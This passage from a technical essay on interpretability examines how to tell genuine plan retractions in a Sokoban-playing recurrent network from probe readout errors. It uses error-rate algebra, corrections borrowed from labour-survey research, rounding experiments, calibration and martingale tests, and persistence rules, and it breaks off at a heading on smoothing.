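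The 2024 study by Taufeeque and colleagues contains a similar conflict. One of its diagrams colours some of a box's arrows red to mark them as incorrect predictions, while the text describes the same arrows as a plan that the network later revised. Both descriptions fit the data because the labels record only the final route.

A little algebra shows why test accuracy can't settle the matter. Let r be the fraction of cases in which the network's present plan differs from what the agent eventually does, and e the fraction in which the probe misreads the present plan. If there are only two possible answers and the two kinds of mismatch are independent, the fraction of readouts scored as errors is

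r(1 − e) + (1 − r)e

The test's error rate alone cannot determine both how often the network changes its plan and how often the probe misreads it. If the error rate is 10%, the probe may be perfect and the network may later change its plan in 10% of cases. It is also possible that the network never changes its plan and the probe misreads it 10% of the time, or that both rates are about 5.3%.

The published scores for the Sokoban probes have the same ambiguity. In the third layer, the box-push probe put an arrow on 0.9% of the squares labelled "never". About nine squares in ten have that label, so that is roughly one such arrow for every two maps. Any of these arrows could be a misreading or a push the network planned and later dropped.

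High accuracy at least limits how often the plan changes and how often the probe misreads it. After the first five steps of an episode, the 2024 box-push probe predicted more than 90% of pushes correctly, even 50 steps ahead. Unless the probe often misread the current plan in ways that happened to match the later pushes, the network can have changed its plan for only a small share of them. The limit is much looser at the start of an episode, when accuracy is lower and retractions are probably more common.

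The labels affect training as well as testing. If the network usually carries out A, the occasional state labelled B will only make the probe slightly less confident in A. But if some feature of the state, such as a box that would block a corridor, regularly distinguishes the cases in which A will fail, the probe can learn to output B whenever that feature is present, even while the network's plan is still A. The probe would then predict the retraction, and its readout would not flip when the retraction happened.

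The tuned lens has a version of this fault. It is trained to make each layer's prediction as close as possible to the model's final output. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability methods, warns that the lens's predictions may therefore resemble the final answer and hide intermediate steps. The review cites evidence that the tuned lens skips these steps more than the simpler logit lens does.

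Adding early states to the probe's training data can therefore make the label problem worse, because their labels are the ones most likely to describe a later plan. Leaving them out, as Taufeeque and colleagues did, gives cleaner labels but means the probe isn't trained on the steps where plans form. One solution would be to stop the network's planning at each early state and use what the agent does next as the label. The corridor levels show that this is possible for at least some moves, since the run without thinking steps provides such a label.

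### Whether nonlinear probes help

A linear probe responds to a given change in the state in the same way everywhere. The response of a nonlinear probe depends on the state. For a small change,

Δm ≈ ∇m(g) · Δg

where the gradient ∇m(g) lists how sensitive the margin is to each activation when the state is g. This flexibility can be useful. If the training data include all three ticks, a nonlinear probe could learn that an activation marks the agent's position at the first tick and a move to the left at the last. It could also learn to ignore an accompanying feature whenever the plan's own activation is strong.

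A nonlinear probe may also detect plans that a linear one misses. *Steerable but Not Decodable* tested linear readouts on directions that make a language model perform a task when added to its activations. The readouts often failed to find the answer in early layers, but the paper acknowledges that a small nonlinear decoder might succeed. If a network switched from storing a plan linearly to storing it nonlinearly, a linear probe would no longer detect the plan and its readout might flip, but a suitable nonlinear probe would still detect it.

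There is little sign of such hidden information in Sokoban, at least for the next move. In the 2024 study, the best single channel for "left" had an F1 of 85.1%, and a linear probe combining many channels had 85.0%. For "right", the figures were 91.7% and 92.2%. The network seems to store these moves in a very simple form. Bush and colleagues tried larger probes that read patches of up to seven by seven squares, but these were also linear, so the results don't show what a nonlinear probe would add.

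Flexibility also has drawbacks. Two nonlinear probes can agree on all the training states and differ widely on others, so the risk at unfamiliar ticks may increase. A nonlinear probe learns from the same labels as a linear one, so it doesn't fix the label problem and may even make it worse. Working out that one push will block a corridor requires combining several facts about the board. A nonlinear probe can do this better than a linear one, so it is more likely to predict the later plan while the network still holds the earlier one.

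Some decoders output a whole sequence of actions, with each prediction depending on the previous ones. If the first action wins by only a small margin, a tiny change in the state might flip that action alone, and the decoder would then choose later actions to fit the new one. This could look like the retraction of an entire plan. The decoder in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* avoids this risk by predicting all the actions at once.

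## Measuring the baseline flip rate

A single flip is seldom enough to tell whether the plan changed or only the readout did. Many flips together are more informative when compared with the baseline flip rate, which is how often the readout flips when there is good reason to think that the plan stays fixed. If a probe flips on 2% of steps under a fixed plan and also on 2% of steps in a hard level, the flips in the hard level are no evidence of retraction.

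### The two-option case

Suppose a box can go only right or down, and the network always plans one or the other. From one step to the next, the plan changes with probability s. The probe's reading of the current plan is either correct or incorrect, and it switches between the two with probability q.

The readout flips when exactly one of these changes happens. If both happen at once, they cancel out. For example, the plan moves from "right" to "down" just as a correct probe becomes mistaken, so the readout remains "right". If the two changes are independent, the observed flip rate is

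f = s(1 − q) + (1 − s)q = q + s(1 − 2q)

The value of q depends on how often the probe is mistaken and how long its mistakes last. Let e be the fraction of readouts that are wrong, and r the correlation between an error at one step and an error at the next. The probability of an error at both steps is e² + r·e(1 − e). Subtracting this from e gives the probability that an error ends, e(1 − e)(1 − r). In the long run errors start as often as they end, so

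q = 2e(1 − e)(1 − r)

The factor of 2 arises because each error can cause two flips, one when it starts and one when it ends. Abowd and Zellner (1985), in *Estimating Gross Labor-Force Flows*, describe the same effect in employment surveys, where a wrong answer and its correction a month later both look like changes in labor-force status. They also note that an error repeated at every interview (r = 1) creates no false changes.

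The table shows what happens when 5% of readouts are wrong and the plan really changes on 1% of steps.

| Correlation r | q | Flips per 1,000 steps | Flips that coincide with a real change | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.095 | 103 | 9 | 9% |
| 0.5 | 0.0475 | 57 | 9.5 | 17% |
| 0.9 | 0.0095 | 19 | 10 | 51% |

When errors come and go at random, about 10% of steps show a flip, and only about one flip in eleven coincides with a real change. When errors tend to last, about half of the flips coincide with a real change. The probe is equally accurate in all three rows, so its accuracy doesn't determine its baseline flip rate.

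Solving the first formula for s gives an estimate of the true rate of change:

s = (f − q) / (1 − 2q)

In the first row, this is (0.1031 − 0.095) / 0.81 = 0.01, the true value. But the estimate is sensitive to small errors in q when q is much larger than s. If a researcher measured q as 0.085 instead of 0.095, the estimate would be 0.022, more than twice the true value, and if they measured it as 0.105, the estimate would be slightly negative.

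Estimating q from the probe's test accuracy is even riskier. If the third row is correct, but a researcher knows only that 5% of readouts are wrong and assumes that r is zero, they will calculate q as 0.095. The observed flip rate is 0.019, so their estimate of s will be about −9%, which is impossible. The baseline therefore has to be measured on pairs of neighbouring steps, because single readouts contain no information about how long errors last.

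### False transitions in employment surveys

Labour economists faced this problem decades ago. The Current Population Survey, a monthly survey of American households, classifies people as employed, unemployed or not in the labour force. Economists measure how often people find, lose or stop looking for work by comparing their answers in successive months. If someone is misclassified in one month, their status appears to change when it didn't.

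Poterba and Summers (1986), in *Reporting Errors and Labor Market Dynamics*, found a baseline in the quality checks of a labour force survey. About a week after the first interview, a second interviewer asked some households about the same week again, so any difference between the answers was an error. Of the people first recorded as unemployed, 16.1% were recorded as out of the labour force in the second interview. Between successive months the figure was 20.9%, so most of the apparent movement from unemployment to out of the labour force could have been error.

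Their correction extends the two-option formula to any number of categories. Let q_ik be the probability that the survey records a person in category k when the true category is i. If F*_ij people truly move from i to j, the number recorded as moving from k to l is

F_kl = Σ_ij q_ik · q_jl · F*_ij

In matrix form this is F = QᵀF*Q, and inverting it gives the true flows:

F* = (Qᵀ)⁻¹ F Q⁻¹

With two classes, equal error rates and r = 0, the matrix version reduces to the formula for f above. A Sokoban probe needs the matrix version because it has five classes. With more than two classes, a readout can also flip from one wrong answer to another, which the two-class formula leaves out.

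The correction cut the number of monthly transitions from 12.60 million to 5.20 million. It raised the number of unemployed people only slightly, from 7.27 million to 7.53 million, because errors in opposite directions mostly cancel in a total. The survey misclassified about 15% of unemployed people but only about 2% of employed people. Probe error rates may differ as much between classes, since "never" is far more common than any direction, so a single q for all classes could be badly wrong.

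Abowd and Zellner's correction was milder, reducing the different kinds of movement by 8% to 49%. One reason is that they took their error rates only from second interviews in which the interviewer could see the original answers. Poterba and Summers found that the two interviews disagreed for about 3% of people in that group, compared with 5.4% when the interviewer could not see the original answers. They suspected that some interviewers had copied the earlier answers to save work. A researcher who looks at the probe's maps while deciding which stretches of a run have a stable plan could underestimate the baseline in the same way.

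### When the correction breaks down

The matrix formula assumes that errors in one month are independent of errors in the next. To test how much this matters, Poterba and Summers supposed that half the population made errors at twice the average rate and the other half made none. Even the most affected flows moved only 16% of the way back to their uncorrected values. In a harsher test, a fifth of the population made all the errors, and the average correction was still 72% as large as before.

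The two tests offer only limited reassurance about probes, because with an overall error rate of 5% they correspond to values of r of only about 0.05 and 0.2. For a probe, r could be far higher, because neighbouring ticks of a network are much closer together than monthly interviews, and a misleading feature such as the agent's position may persist for several ticks.

The correction can also produce impossible estimates. For men aged 25 to 59, Poterba and Summers estimated that negative numbers of people moved between employment and being out of the labour force, although the margins of error included positive values.

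*Are Labor Market Indicators Telling the Truth?* (Shibata, 2019) avoids impossible probabilities by using a hidden Markov model, in which an unseen true state changes over time and is observed with error. The model estimates the error rates and the true transition rates together from three successive months of data, without a second interview. If someone appears as unemployed, then out of the labour force, then unemployed again, the model treats the middle answer as a possible error.

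A similar model could be fitted to readouts such as "right, down, right", but a network that drops a plan and then restores it would also produce this sequence. Shibata's model separates errors from real changes only because it assumes that each month's error depends only on that month's true state, and that the next true state depends only on the current one. Such assumptions affect the estimates. Shibata's estimate of unemployment is on average 0.8 percentage points above the official rate, while a related method with a weaker assumption about the true transitions gives an estimate about 2.1 points above it, though for a slightly different period.

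Even the direction of the correction is uncertain. Feng, Hu and Sun (2025), in *A Generalized Model of Misclassification Errors and Labor Force Dynamics*, allowed for persistent errors and for more complicated true transitions, and concluded that the raw data understate how much people move. The two-option formula could never give this result for a state that changes less than half the time, because

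f − s = q(1 − 2s)

is then never negative. To understate the true rate, errors must be linked to the changes themselves.

This can easily happen with probes. Let q₀ be the probability that the probe switches between correct and mistaken when the plan stays the same, and q₁ the probability when the plan changes. Then

f = s(1 − q₁) + (1 − s)q₀

If the label problem has caused a probe to learn to predict the plan that the network will adopt later, the probe is wrong before a retraction and becomes correct when the retraction happens. Then q₁ is 1, and the readout doesn't flip at any real change. A baseline taken from periods with a fixed plan would not reveal this, because it can only measure q₀.

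### Choosing steps where the plan is fixed

A researcher can't check a probe's reading with a second interview, so they have to find or create conditions in which the plan should not change. One option is to use levels with only one viable plan, such as a single box in a passage that leads to a single target. A conventional search program can confirm that no other solution exists. But the network may still begin with a plan that doesn't work, as in the invented two-by-two level above, so the researcher should start counting flips only when the network would act on the viable plan.

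A more serious problem is that these levels are easy. With no rival route, the margin is probably large, and a disturbance that would flip the readout in a harder level may have no effect. The measured q is then too low for hard levels, and the formula overestimates how many of their flips are changes of plan. Comparing only steps that start with similar margins would help, though small margins may have different causes in easy and hard levels.

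Another option is to measure the flip rate after the plan has settled. This keeps the walls, boxes and possible routes the same. However, the activations may have settled along with the plan, in which case late steps have fewer disturbances than early ones. The measurement is also circular if "settled" means that the readout has stopped flipping, because the baseline will then be close to zero by definition.

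We also can't assume that a plan is final after a fixed amount of thinking. In their 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues tested their network on levels from outside its training set. It solved one level with up to 16 thinking steps but failed with 32 or more, and it needed 128 steps to solve another. In both levels, something that affected the network's later moves must have changed long after the first few steps.

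Researchers can also measure a probe before there is anything to decode. *Primate-like perceptual decision making emerges through deep recurrent reinforcement learning* (2026) trained agents to judge whether a field of moving dots was drifting left or right, then decoded each agent's choice as a single number, positive for one direction and negative for the other. When the dots first appeared, this number averaged 2.2 instead of zero, so the decoder's output was already biased towards one direction before the agent had seen any motion.

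The study therefore used 2.2 as its threshold for changes of mind. For example, if an agent finally chose left (a negative value), an earlier value of 1 did not count as a plan to go right. A change also had to last at least four time steps to count. Adjusting the threshold removes a constant bias, but it doesn't measure how much the value fluctuates once a decision is under way.

### Repeating a run with different rounding

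A researcher can also run the same network on the same input twice, changing only something that should not matter, such as the batch size (the number of inputs processed together) or the format in which the computer stores numbers. Computers round after each arithmetic operation, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give slightly different sums. The batch size can change that order, and the number format affects the rounding.

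In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) measured how much these differences affect probes on three language models with four to eight billion parameters. Khatri trained 768 linear and nonlinear probes to detect either spam messages or the sentiment of film reviews, then tested each probe on activations from runs with other batch sizes and number formats.

Khatri counted individual changes by applying the same probe to the same example in two runs. The probes read the network state at the end of the prompt or after the model had generated 5, 10 or 20 tokens (words or parts of words). The table separates examples by whether both runs generated the same tokens at the points the study checked.

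| Where the probe read | Verdicts that changed | Same generated text | Different generated text | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of prompt | 0.08% | 0.07% | 0.11% | 0.04 points |
| Token 5 | 0.87% | 0.12% | 3.75% | 0.18 points |
| Token 10 | 1.64% | 0.13% | 7.48% | 0.23 points |
| Token 20 | 2.76% | 0.15% | 12.87% | 0.31 points |

At the prompt, where the text was identical in both runs, only 0.076% of verdicts changed, or about one in 1,300. When the runs used the most precise format (32 bits per number) and differed only in batch size, none of 201,960 verdicts changed. By token 20, 12.9% of verdicts changed where the text had diverged, compared with 0.15% where it had not. Most of the changes therefore occurred because the model had written different text, and had little to do with the probe.

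The change in accuracy understates how many verdicts changed, because new correct answers offset many of the new errors. At token 20, 6,671 verdicts changed in one direction and 6,813 in the other. The share of verdicts that changed was two to nine times the average change in accuracy.

Just as two runs of a language model can produce different text, two runs of a Sokoban network can make different moves. If two moves have almost equal scores, rounding may decide between them, and the boards differ from then on. This could happen more often than probe flips. With one of the less precise formats, changing the batch size altered 2.1% of the language models' next-token choices but only 0.14% of the probes' classifications at the same position. Repeated runs of a Sokoban network should therefore stop at the first different move, or use thinking steps, during which moves have no effect.

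Even then, a difference between runs isn't always probe instability. In Khatri's models, rounding differences hardly grew from one layer to the next, but a DRC repeatedly feeds its state back into itself, and competition between routes can enlarge a small lead. When two routes are nearly tied, rounding might cause one run to settle on "right" and another on "down", and a good probe should then give a different answer for each run.

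For the most part, though, these rates are lower bounds on the baseline flip rate. They come from comparing two runs at the same moment, whereas a flip is a change between two moments. The agent's position and the network's tick are the same in both runs, and any feature that merely accompanies the plan has changed in the same way. The comparison therefore excludes these causes of instability and measures only the effect of rounding.

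The baseline flip rate may be higher in other settings. Khatri's two tasks were fairly easy yes-or-no questions, and the counts of individual verdict changes come only from probes on the final layer. Each probe was trained once, so the study doesn't show whether retraining would have changed more verdicts than rounding did.

### Pacing and time-matched steps

Some measurements test whether one kind of step produces more changes than another. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) made this comparison for the agent's pacing loops. They suspected that the network uses pacing to gain time for planning, and they identified 13,702 loops in medium-difficulty levels.

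Plans tend to grow quickly early in an episode, when most pacing also occurs, so comparing pacing steps with all other steps would mix the effect of pacing with the effect of timing. Each pacing step was therefore paired with a step at the same time in a randomly chosen episode where the agent wasn't pacing. On hard levels, plans grew by 1.37 squares per step at the matched times, about two-thirds of the 2.03 during pacing, so most of the growth during pacing would have been expected without it.

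The probe's F1 improved by 0.96 percentage points per step during pacing and 0.60 outside it. On medium levels the figures were 1.40 and 0.84. The ranges for individual steps overlapped, so some loops improved F1 no more than ordinary play did. Further experiments support the idea that pacing gives the network time to plan, including one in which six thinking steps at the start of an episode removed about 75% of the early loops.

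Matching steps by time leaves other differences. Plans had a lower F1 at the start of pacing than at the matched times, so the pacing plans had more room to improve. Also matching steps by the plan's current length or quality would address this. Execution may also explain part of the gap in growth, because a push usually removes an arrow from the map, and pushes can happen during ordinary steps but not pacing steps. This effect is probably small, because on average the agent doesn't push its first box until after the sixth step.

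For the study of retraction, the main drawback is that plan length is a net count:

change in length = additions − deletions

A plan that gains two arrows and loses none grows by two squares, and so does a plan that gains 12 and loses 10. An arrow that turns from "right" to "down" doesn't change the plan's length. The pacing result shows that plans grow faster in loops, but it doesn't show whether the network retracts more, less, or the same amount during pacing.

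To measure the baseline flip rate, a researcher would have to count additions, deletions and changes of direction separately, leaving out squares where the agent had just made the planned push. The researcher should divide additions by the number of blank squares, and deletions and changes of direction by the number of arrows already in the plan, since a long plan can lose more arrows than a short one.

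Additions and deletions need their own baselines, because errors that cancel in the net count don't cancel when the two are counted separately. For example, Bush and colleagues' third-layer box-push probe put an arrow on a "never" square about once in every two maps. If these arrows were all misreadings that lasted a single tick, they would produce about one extra addition and one extra deletion every two ticks, with no effect on the average length of the plan.

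### Many squares and many ticks

A map has 64 squares, and five thinking steps produce 15 maps, so there are 64 × 14 = 896 opportunities for a flip in one level. Even if q is only 0.1%, the expected number of false flips is 0.9. If they are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.001)⁸⁹⁶ ≈ 0.59

About 900 false flips would occur over 1,000 levels. Someone looking for a few that resemble sensible corrections would probably find them. The simplest protection is to choose in advance which square to check, such as the entrance of a corridor that the first push would block, and what change to expect there.

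If the search has to cover the whole map, each flip needs stronger evidence. A researcher can calculate a p-value for each candidate flip as the fraction of baseline steps in which the margin moved at least as far in the same direction. The Bonferroni correction divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests. For 896 tests the threshold is about 0.00006, so even a flip larger than any in the baseline would need about 18,000 baseline comparisons to pass.

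The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict, and accepts some false positives in return for missing fewer real changes. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest k for which

p_(k) ≤ 0.05 · k / m

The researcher then accepts the k smallest. If the tests are independent, or related in certain ways, at most 5% of the accepted flips will be false on average.

Readouts on a map are far from independent. When a network drops a route across eight squares, eight arrows may disappear within a few ticks, and an error in a feature that covers the whole board can affect many squares at once. One way to handle this is to record the largest movement of any margin in each baseline episode, then count a flip in a new episode only if its movement is larger than 95% of these maxima. This accounts for all the squares and ticks together, however they depend on each other. Neighbouring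 arrows that change at about the same time should still count as one event, or dropping a long route will look like many retractions.

### Resampling whole episodes

The same dependence affects the margin of error of a flip rate. With 1,000 episodes there are 896,000 comparisons, but they don't contain as much information as 896,000 independent ones. If every episode has m comparisons and the correlation between two comparisons in the same episode averages ρ, the variance of the estimated rate is larger by a factor of

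1 + (m − 1)ρ

For m = 896 and a correlation of only 0.01, this is almost 10, so the true margin of error is about three times as wide as one calculated without accounting for the correlation.

The bootstrap can account for this if it resamples whole episodes. A researcher with 1,000 episodes draws 1,000 of them at random, allowing repeats, and calculates the flip rate. After many such draws, the middle 95% of the flip rates gives a confidence interval. Each draw keeps all of an episode's squares and ticks together, so the interval reflects how much episodes differ. If several episodes use the same level, the researcher should draw levels instead.

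Taufeeque and colleagues resampled levels in this way to estimate how long the agent takes to place each box. *The (Butter)fly Dream* (2026), which probes a model of a visual system, resampled whole sequences of frames for one of its comparisons.

Uncertainty in q also adds uncertainty to the estimate of s. Poterba and Summers generated 1,000 artificial versions of their second-interview data and repeated the whole correction with each. For a probe, the researcher would repeatedly draw new baseline episodes to calculate q and new test episodes to calculate f, then combine them into an estimate of s. The researcher should keep any negative estimates, because replacing them with zero would raise the average and could make a network that never changes its plan appear to do so.

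## Calibration, confidence thresholds and persistence rules

A flip rate ignores the probe's confidence. A readout that goes from 51% "right" to 51% "down" counts the same as one that goes from 99% to 99%. Confidence can help to separate retractions from probe instability, but only if the probabilities are accurate. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, call a classifier perfectly calibrated if, for every p from 0 to 1,

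P(top answer is right | confidence = p) = p

Of 100 readouts with 80% confidence, about 80 should therefore be right.

### Reliability diagrams and temperature scaling

To draw a reliability diagram, a researcher sorts readouts into bins by confidence and plots the share of right answers in each bin against the bin's average confidence. A calibrated probe gives points on the diagonal, and an overconfident one gives points below it. The expected calibration error (ECE) summarizes the gaps:

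ECE = Σ_m (n_m / n) · |acc_m − conf_m|

Here n_m is the number of readouts in bin m, n is the total number of readouts, acc_m is the fraction of readouts in bin m that are correct, and conf_m is their average confidence.

Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, used this measure on a language model that forecasts news events. Their probe, which predicted whether the model's forecast would turn out to be correct, had an ECE of 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the confidence the model stated in words. Forecasts with a stated confidence of 93% were right only 70% of the time. Yet the probe and the stated confidence ranked forecasts equally well, each giving a correct forecast higher confidence than an incorrect one about 76% of the time. A probe can thus separate right from wrong answers well and still give misleading probabilities. The probe's calibration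 was worse on questions from two other news sources, where its ECE was 0.064 and 0.140.

A low ECE can be misleading for Sokoban probes because "never" is so common. Suppose 90% of readouts are "never" with a gap of one percentage point between confidence and accuracy, the other 10% are arrows with a gap of 15 points, and the two groups fall into different bins. The ECE is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.15 = 0.024, which looks good even though the arrows are badly overconfident.

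Temperature scaling is a simple way to correct overconfidence. It divides every score by the same positive number T, the temperature, before turning the scores into probabilities:

P(class k) = exp(s_k / T) / Σ_j exp(s_j / T)

A temperature above 1 makes the probe less confident. Researchers choose T on data they did not use for training, usually by maximizing the probability of the correct answers. *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers* (2024) mentions minimizing the ECE as an alternative. In one test by Guo and colleagues, temperature scaling reduced the ECE of a 110-layer image classifier from 16.5% to 1.3%.

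Temperature scaling divides all the scores by T, which doesn't change their order, so it can't create or remove a flip. It only changes the probe's confidence. If the score for "right" is 3 higher than the score for "down" and the other classes are negligible, the probe's confidence is 95% at T = 1 and 82% at T = 2. A researcher who counts only readouts above 90% would keep this one at T = 1 and discard it at T = 2.

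### Confidence in an action and in a plan

The Sokoban probes learn from what the agent eventually does, so calibration against the same labels concerns the eventual action. The probability that the agent will push a box right is

P(right) = P(held) · P(right | held) + P(not held) · P(right | not held)

where "held" means that the network currently holds the plan to push right. Suppose a probe can tell with certainty that the network holds this plan, but the network later drops it in 30% of such states and pushes the box another way. A calibrated probability for "right" is then 70%, and a threshold of 80% would discard a perfect reading of the present plan. The opposite can also happen. If the network has not yet planned for a square, but on 90% of similar boards the agent ends up pushing right, a calibrated probe gives "right" 90% when there is no plan to retract.

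Ashok and May (2025), in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, trained linear probes to predict a language model's final answer from its state at the end of the prompt, before it had written any reasoning. They point out that if the reasoning affects the answer at all, some of these early states can't contain enough information to determine it. A probe should have low confidence on those states, and improving the probe wouldn't change that.

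To calibrate a probe for a network's current plan, a researcher needs labels that show what the network would do if it stopped planning now. Sarfati and colleagues obtained something similar by making a larger forecasting model answer without reasoning first. This immediate answer matched the one the model most often gave after reasoning on 67% of test questions. On the other third, the two differed, so a probe calibrated to predict one could be badly wrong about the other.

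### Calibration near a flip

Good average calibration can hide large errors in a small group of readouts. *Beyond calibration* (2022) explains that a calibrated score is only the average true probability of the cases that receive it. Some cases may have a much higher probability than the score and others a much lower one, and *Reconfidencing LLMs from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (2024) notes that these errors can cancel out, leaving a measured calibration error of zero.

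Suppose that 5% of the readouts with 90% confidence come just after a flip. If the probe is right 94% of the time on the other readouts and 14% of the time just after a flip, its overall accuracy is

0.95 × 0.94 + 0.05 × 0.14 = 0.90

The reliability diagram would show perfect calibration at 90%, but the probe would usually be wrong on the readouts that matter for detecting a retraction.

A researcher can check for this by drawing separate diagrams for each tick, each class and each range of distances from a flip. Ashok and May found a calibration difference between positions in the prompt. On one set of questions, probes that read the first quarter of the question were barely better than chance but slightly more confident than probes that read the end. The Sokoban probes may have a similar problem at intermediate ticks, because Bush and colleagues trained them only on last ticks. Fitting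 a separate temperature for each tick would help if the probe were overconfident or underconfident across the whole tick, but it couldn't correct opposite errors in two classes.

Distance from a flip can mean the current margin, the time since the last flip, or the time until the next one. The first two are known at the moment of the readout, so if the probe is poorly calibrated when readouts are grouped by either one, its probabilities could be improved. The time until the next flip is known only afterward. Even an ideal forecaster will often be wrong shortly before changing its answer, just as forecasts of sunshine look bad if we count only those later changed to rain. Low accuracy before a flip is therefore not evidence of a faulty probe.

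These groups can be small. With 25 independent readouts in a group, the measured accuracy has a margin of error of up to about 20 percentage points, but readouts from the same episode are not independent.

### The martingale test

Calibration tests each readout separately, while the martingale test checks how the probabilities change from one tick to the next. Let p_t be the probe's probability at tick t that the next push off a square will go right. If the readouts are coherent forecasts from accumulating information, p_t already accounts for any predictable rise or fall, so the expected value of p_{t+1}, given everything known at t, is p_t. A sequence with this property is called a martingale.

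Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, turned this property into a test. They measured movement as the squared change in probability and uncertainty as p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at 50% and zero at certainty. Expanding the squares gives

(p_{t+1} − p_t)² − [p_t(1 − p_t) − p_{t+1}(1 − p_{t+1})] = (2p_t − 1)(p_t − p_{t+1})

The first factor on the right is fixed at time t and the second averages zero, so the expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty. If the outcome eventually becomes certain, the total expected movement from a starting probability p is p(1 − p).

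Augenblick and Rabin illustrate this with two fair coins and the probability that both land heads. It starts at 25%. If the first coin lands tails, the probability falls to zero and the movement is 1/16. If the first coin lands heads, it rises to 50% and then goes to 0% or 100%, for a total movement of 5/16. The average is 3/16, which is 0.25 × 0.75.

The same reasoning limits how often a confident forecast can collapse. Start when the probe first reaches 90%, and let q be the probability that it later falls to 10% or below. If we stop following the forecast at the first such fall, or at the outcome if there is no fall, its expected value must still be at least 0.9. It is at most 0.1 in the cases that fall and at most 1 in the others, so

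0.9 ≤ 0.1q + 1(1 − q), which gives q ≤ 1/9

At most one in nine forecasts at 90% should later fall to 10% or below. If 300 out of 900 fell that far, the rate would be three times the limit. The limit is one in four for a fall from 80% to 20%, and one in 19 for a fall from 95% to 5%. The forecast must concern the same push throughout, so the count for a square must stop when the agent makes that push.

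A single run can also fail the test. Augenblick and Rabin proved that, for a coherent forecast that starts at 50% and ends in certainty, the total movement exceeds 2.07 at most 5% of the time. Each swing between 10% and 90% adds 0.64, so four swings exceed this limit. For Sokoban's five classes, a researcher can add up the movement of all five probabilities and compare it with the fall in 1 − Σ_k p_k².

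### Where excess movement comes from

Probe errors can cause excess movement. Augenblick and Rabin show that independent errors with variance σ² in successive readouts add 2σ² to the expected movement at each step. Errors of about 10 percentage points (σ = 0.1) would add 0.02 per step, or 0.28 over the 14 steps between 15 ticks. That is more than the total movement of 0.25 expected from a forecast that starts at 50%.

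Excess movement can also come from the network. Coherent forecasts must use accumulating information, but the probe has no memory and reads only the present state. If the network no longer represents something, or moves it to channels that the probe doesn't read, the probe loses that information. Suppose the state carries information about the plan on odd ticks but not on even ticks. The probe gives "right" a probability of either 90% or 10% on odd ticks and 50% on even ticks. Every readout is calibrated, but the probability moves by 0.4 at each tick. The squared changes add up to 0.32 every two ticks, with no lasting fall in uncertainty.

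Real retractions can also cause excess movement. A probe that perfectly identifies the current plan and always assigns it 99% would fail the test if the network changed its plan often, because 99% would be overconfident as a forecast of the action. The test can therefore show that the readouts aren't coherent forecasts, but not whether the probe or the network is the cause.

Studies of language models show how much errors in estimating beliefs can affect the result. In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) had language models choose chemical and biological experiments, then used a second model to estimate the first models' beliefs from their written reasoning. To check this method, they simulated an ideal reasoner and added noise to its beliefs. The noise produced excess movement of 0.024 per step, which made the ideal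 reasoner appear to overreact.

Their correction uses the fact that a brief error moves the reading away and then back. Let d_t be the change in the reading at step t. For an ideal reasoner with independent errors,

2σ² = −2 · E[d_t · d_{t−1}]

Subtracting this estimate brought the simulated excess to almost zero, but the language models still overreacted to new results after the correction. A similar correction for a Sokoban probe would miss errors that last for many ticks. It would also treat a plan that the network dropped and quickly restored as noise, because both move the probe's reading away and back.

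He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, found the opposite pattern. As language models reasoned, their beliefs tended to move further in the direction they had favoured at the start. Independent noise can't explain this result, because it would make beliefs appear to move back towards the average. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B's predictions drifted when it answered the same question repeatedly, but only at first. A network can therefore break the martingale property in either direction, perhaps only early in its computation, so a violation doesn't necessarily come from the probe.

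### One threshold or two

The simplest way to use confidence is to set a single threshold, such as counting a plan as held only when its probability is at least 70%. This removes many flips between weak readouts, but the probability can cross the threshold repeatedly. If the probability of "right" is 82%, 69%, 72%, 68%, 71% and then 30%, the plan is counted as lost three times.

A two-threshold rule, also called hysteresis, requires more confidence to start recording a plan than to keep it. With thresholds of 80% and 40%, the same sequence has only one loss, at the final tick. Household thermostats use the same principle to avoid repeatedly switching the heating on and off when the temperature is near its target.

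The rule is biased towards the plan recorded first. If the probe's probability for "right" falls slowly to 45% while "down" rises to 55%, the recorded plan is still "right". A slow retraction may therefore appear late, or not at all if the run ends first.

### Persistence rules

A persistence rule counts a new readout only if it lasts for k steps. It is good at removing errors that last a single tick, such as those that the first-tick position marker could cause. Its effect on other errors depends on how long they last.

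Take the two-option case again, with a fraction e of readouts wrong and a correlation r between errors at neighbouring steps. Assume that the chance of an error depends only on whether the previous readout was wrong. After a correct readout, the chance that a new error begins at the next step is e(1 − r). An existing error continues with probability e + r(1 − e). The chance of a false start that lasts at least k steps is therefore

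e(1 − r) · [e + r(1 − e)]^(k−1)

With e = 0.05 and independent errors, a three-step rule reduces false starts from 0.05 to 0.000125 per step, a factor of 400. If errors at consecutive steps have a correlation of 0.9, each error continues to the next step with probability 0.905, and the rule reduces false starts only from 0.005 to about 0.004 per step.

Longer rules also miss more real changes. In the last column of the table, a retracted plan has a 20% chance of returning at each tick, so a retraction lasts five ticks on average. The probe reads it correctly throughout.

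| Steps required | False starts per 1,000 steps, independent errors | False starts per 1,000 steps, correlation 0.9 | Real retractions missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 5.0 | 0% |
| 2 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 20% |
| 3 | 0.125 | 4.1 | 36% |
| 5 | 0.0003 | 3.4 | 59% |

If errors are independent, a two-step rule removes 95% of the false starts and misses a fifth of the retractions, which may be a good trade. If errors tend to last, even a five-step rule removes only a third of the false starts, and it misses more than half of the retractions. Better calibration data or a better probe would then help more than a longer rule. The researcher therefore needs to know how long errors last before choosing k, and can measure this in the same episodes used to measure the baseline flip rate.

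The unit of k matters too. In a DRC, a three-tick rule covers only one step of the game, so it can't remove errors that last a full step. Requiring three full steps is much stricter, but many of the changes Bush and colleagues observed during thinking steps happened within a few ticks.

### Smoothing

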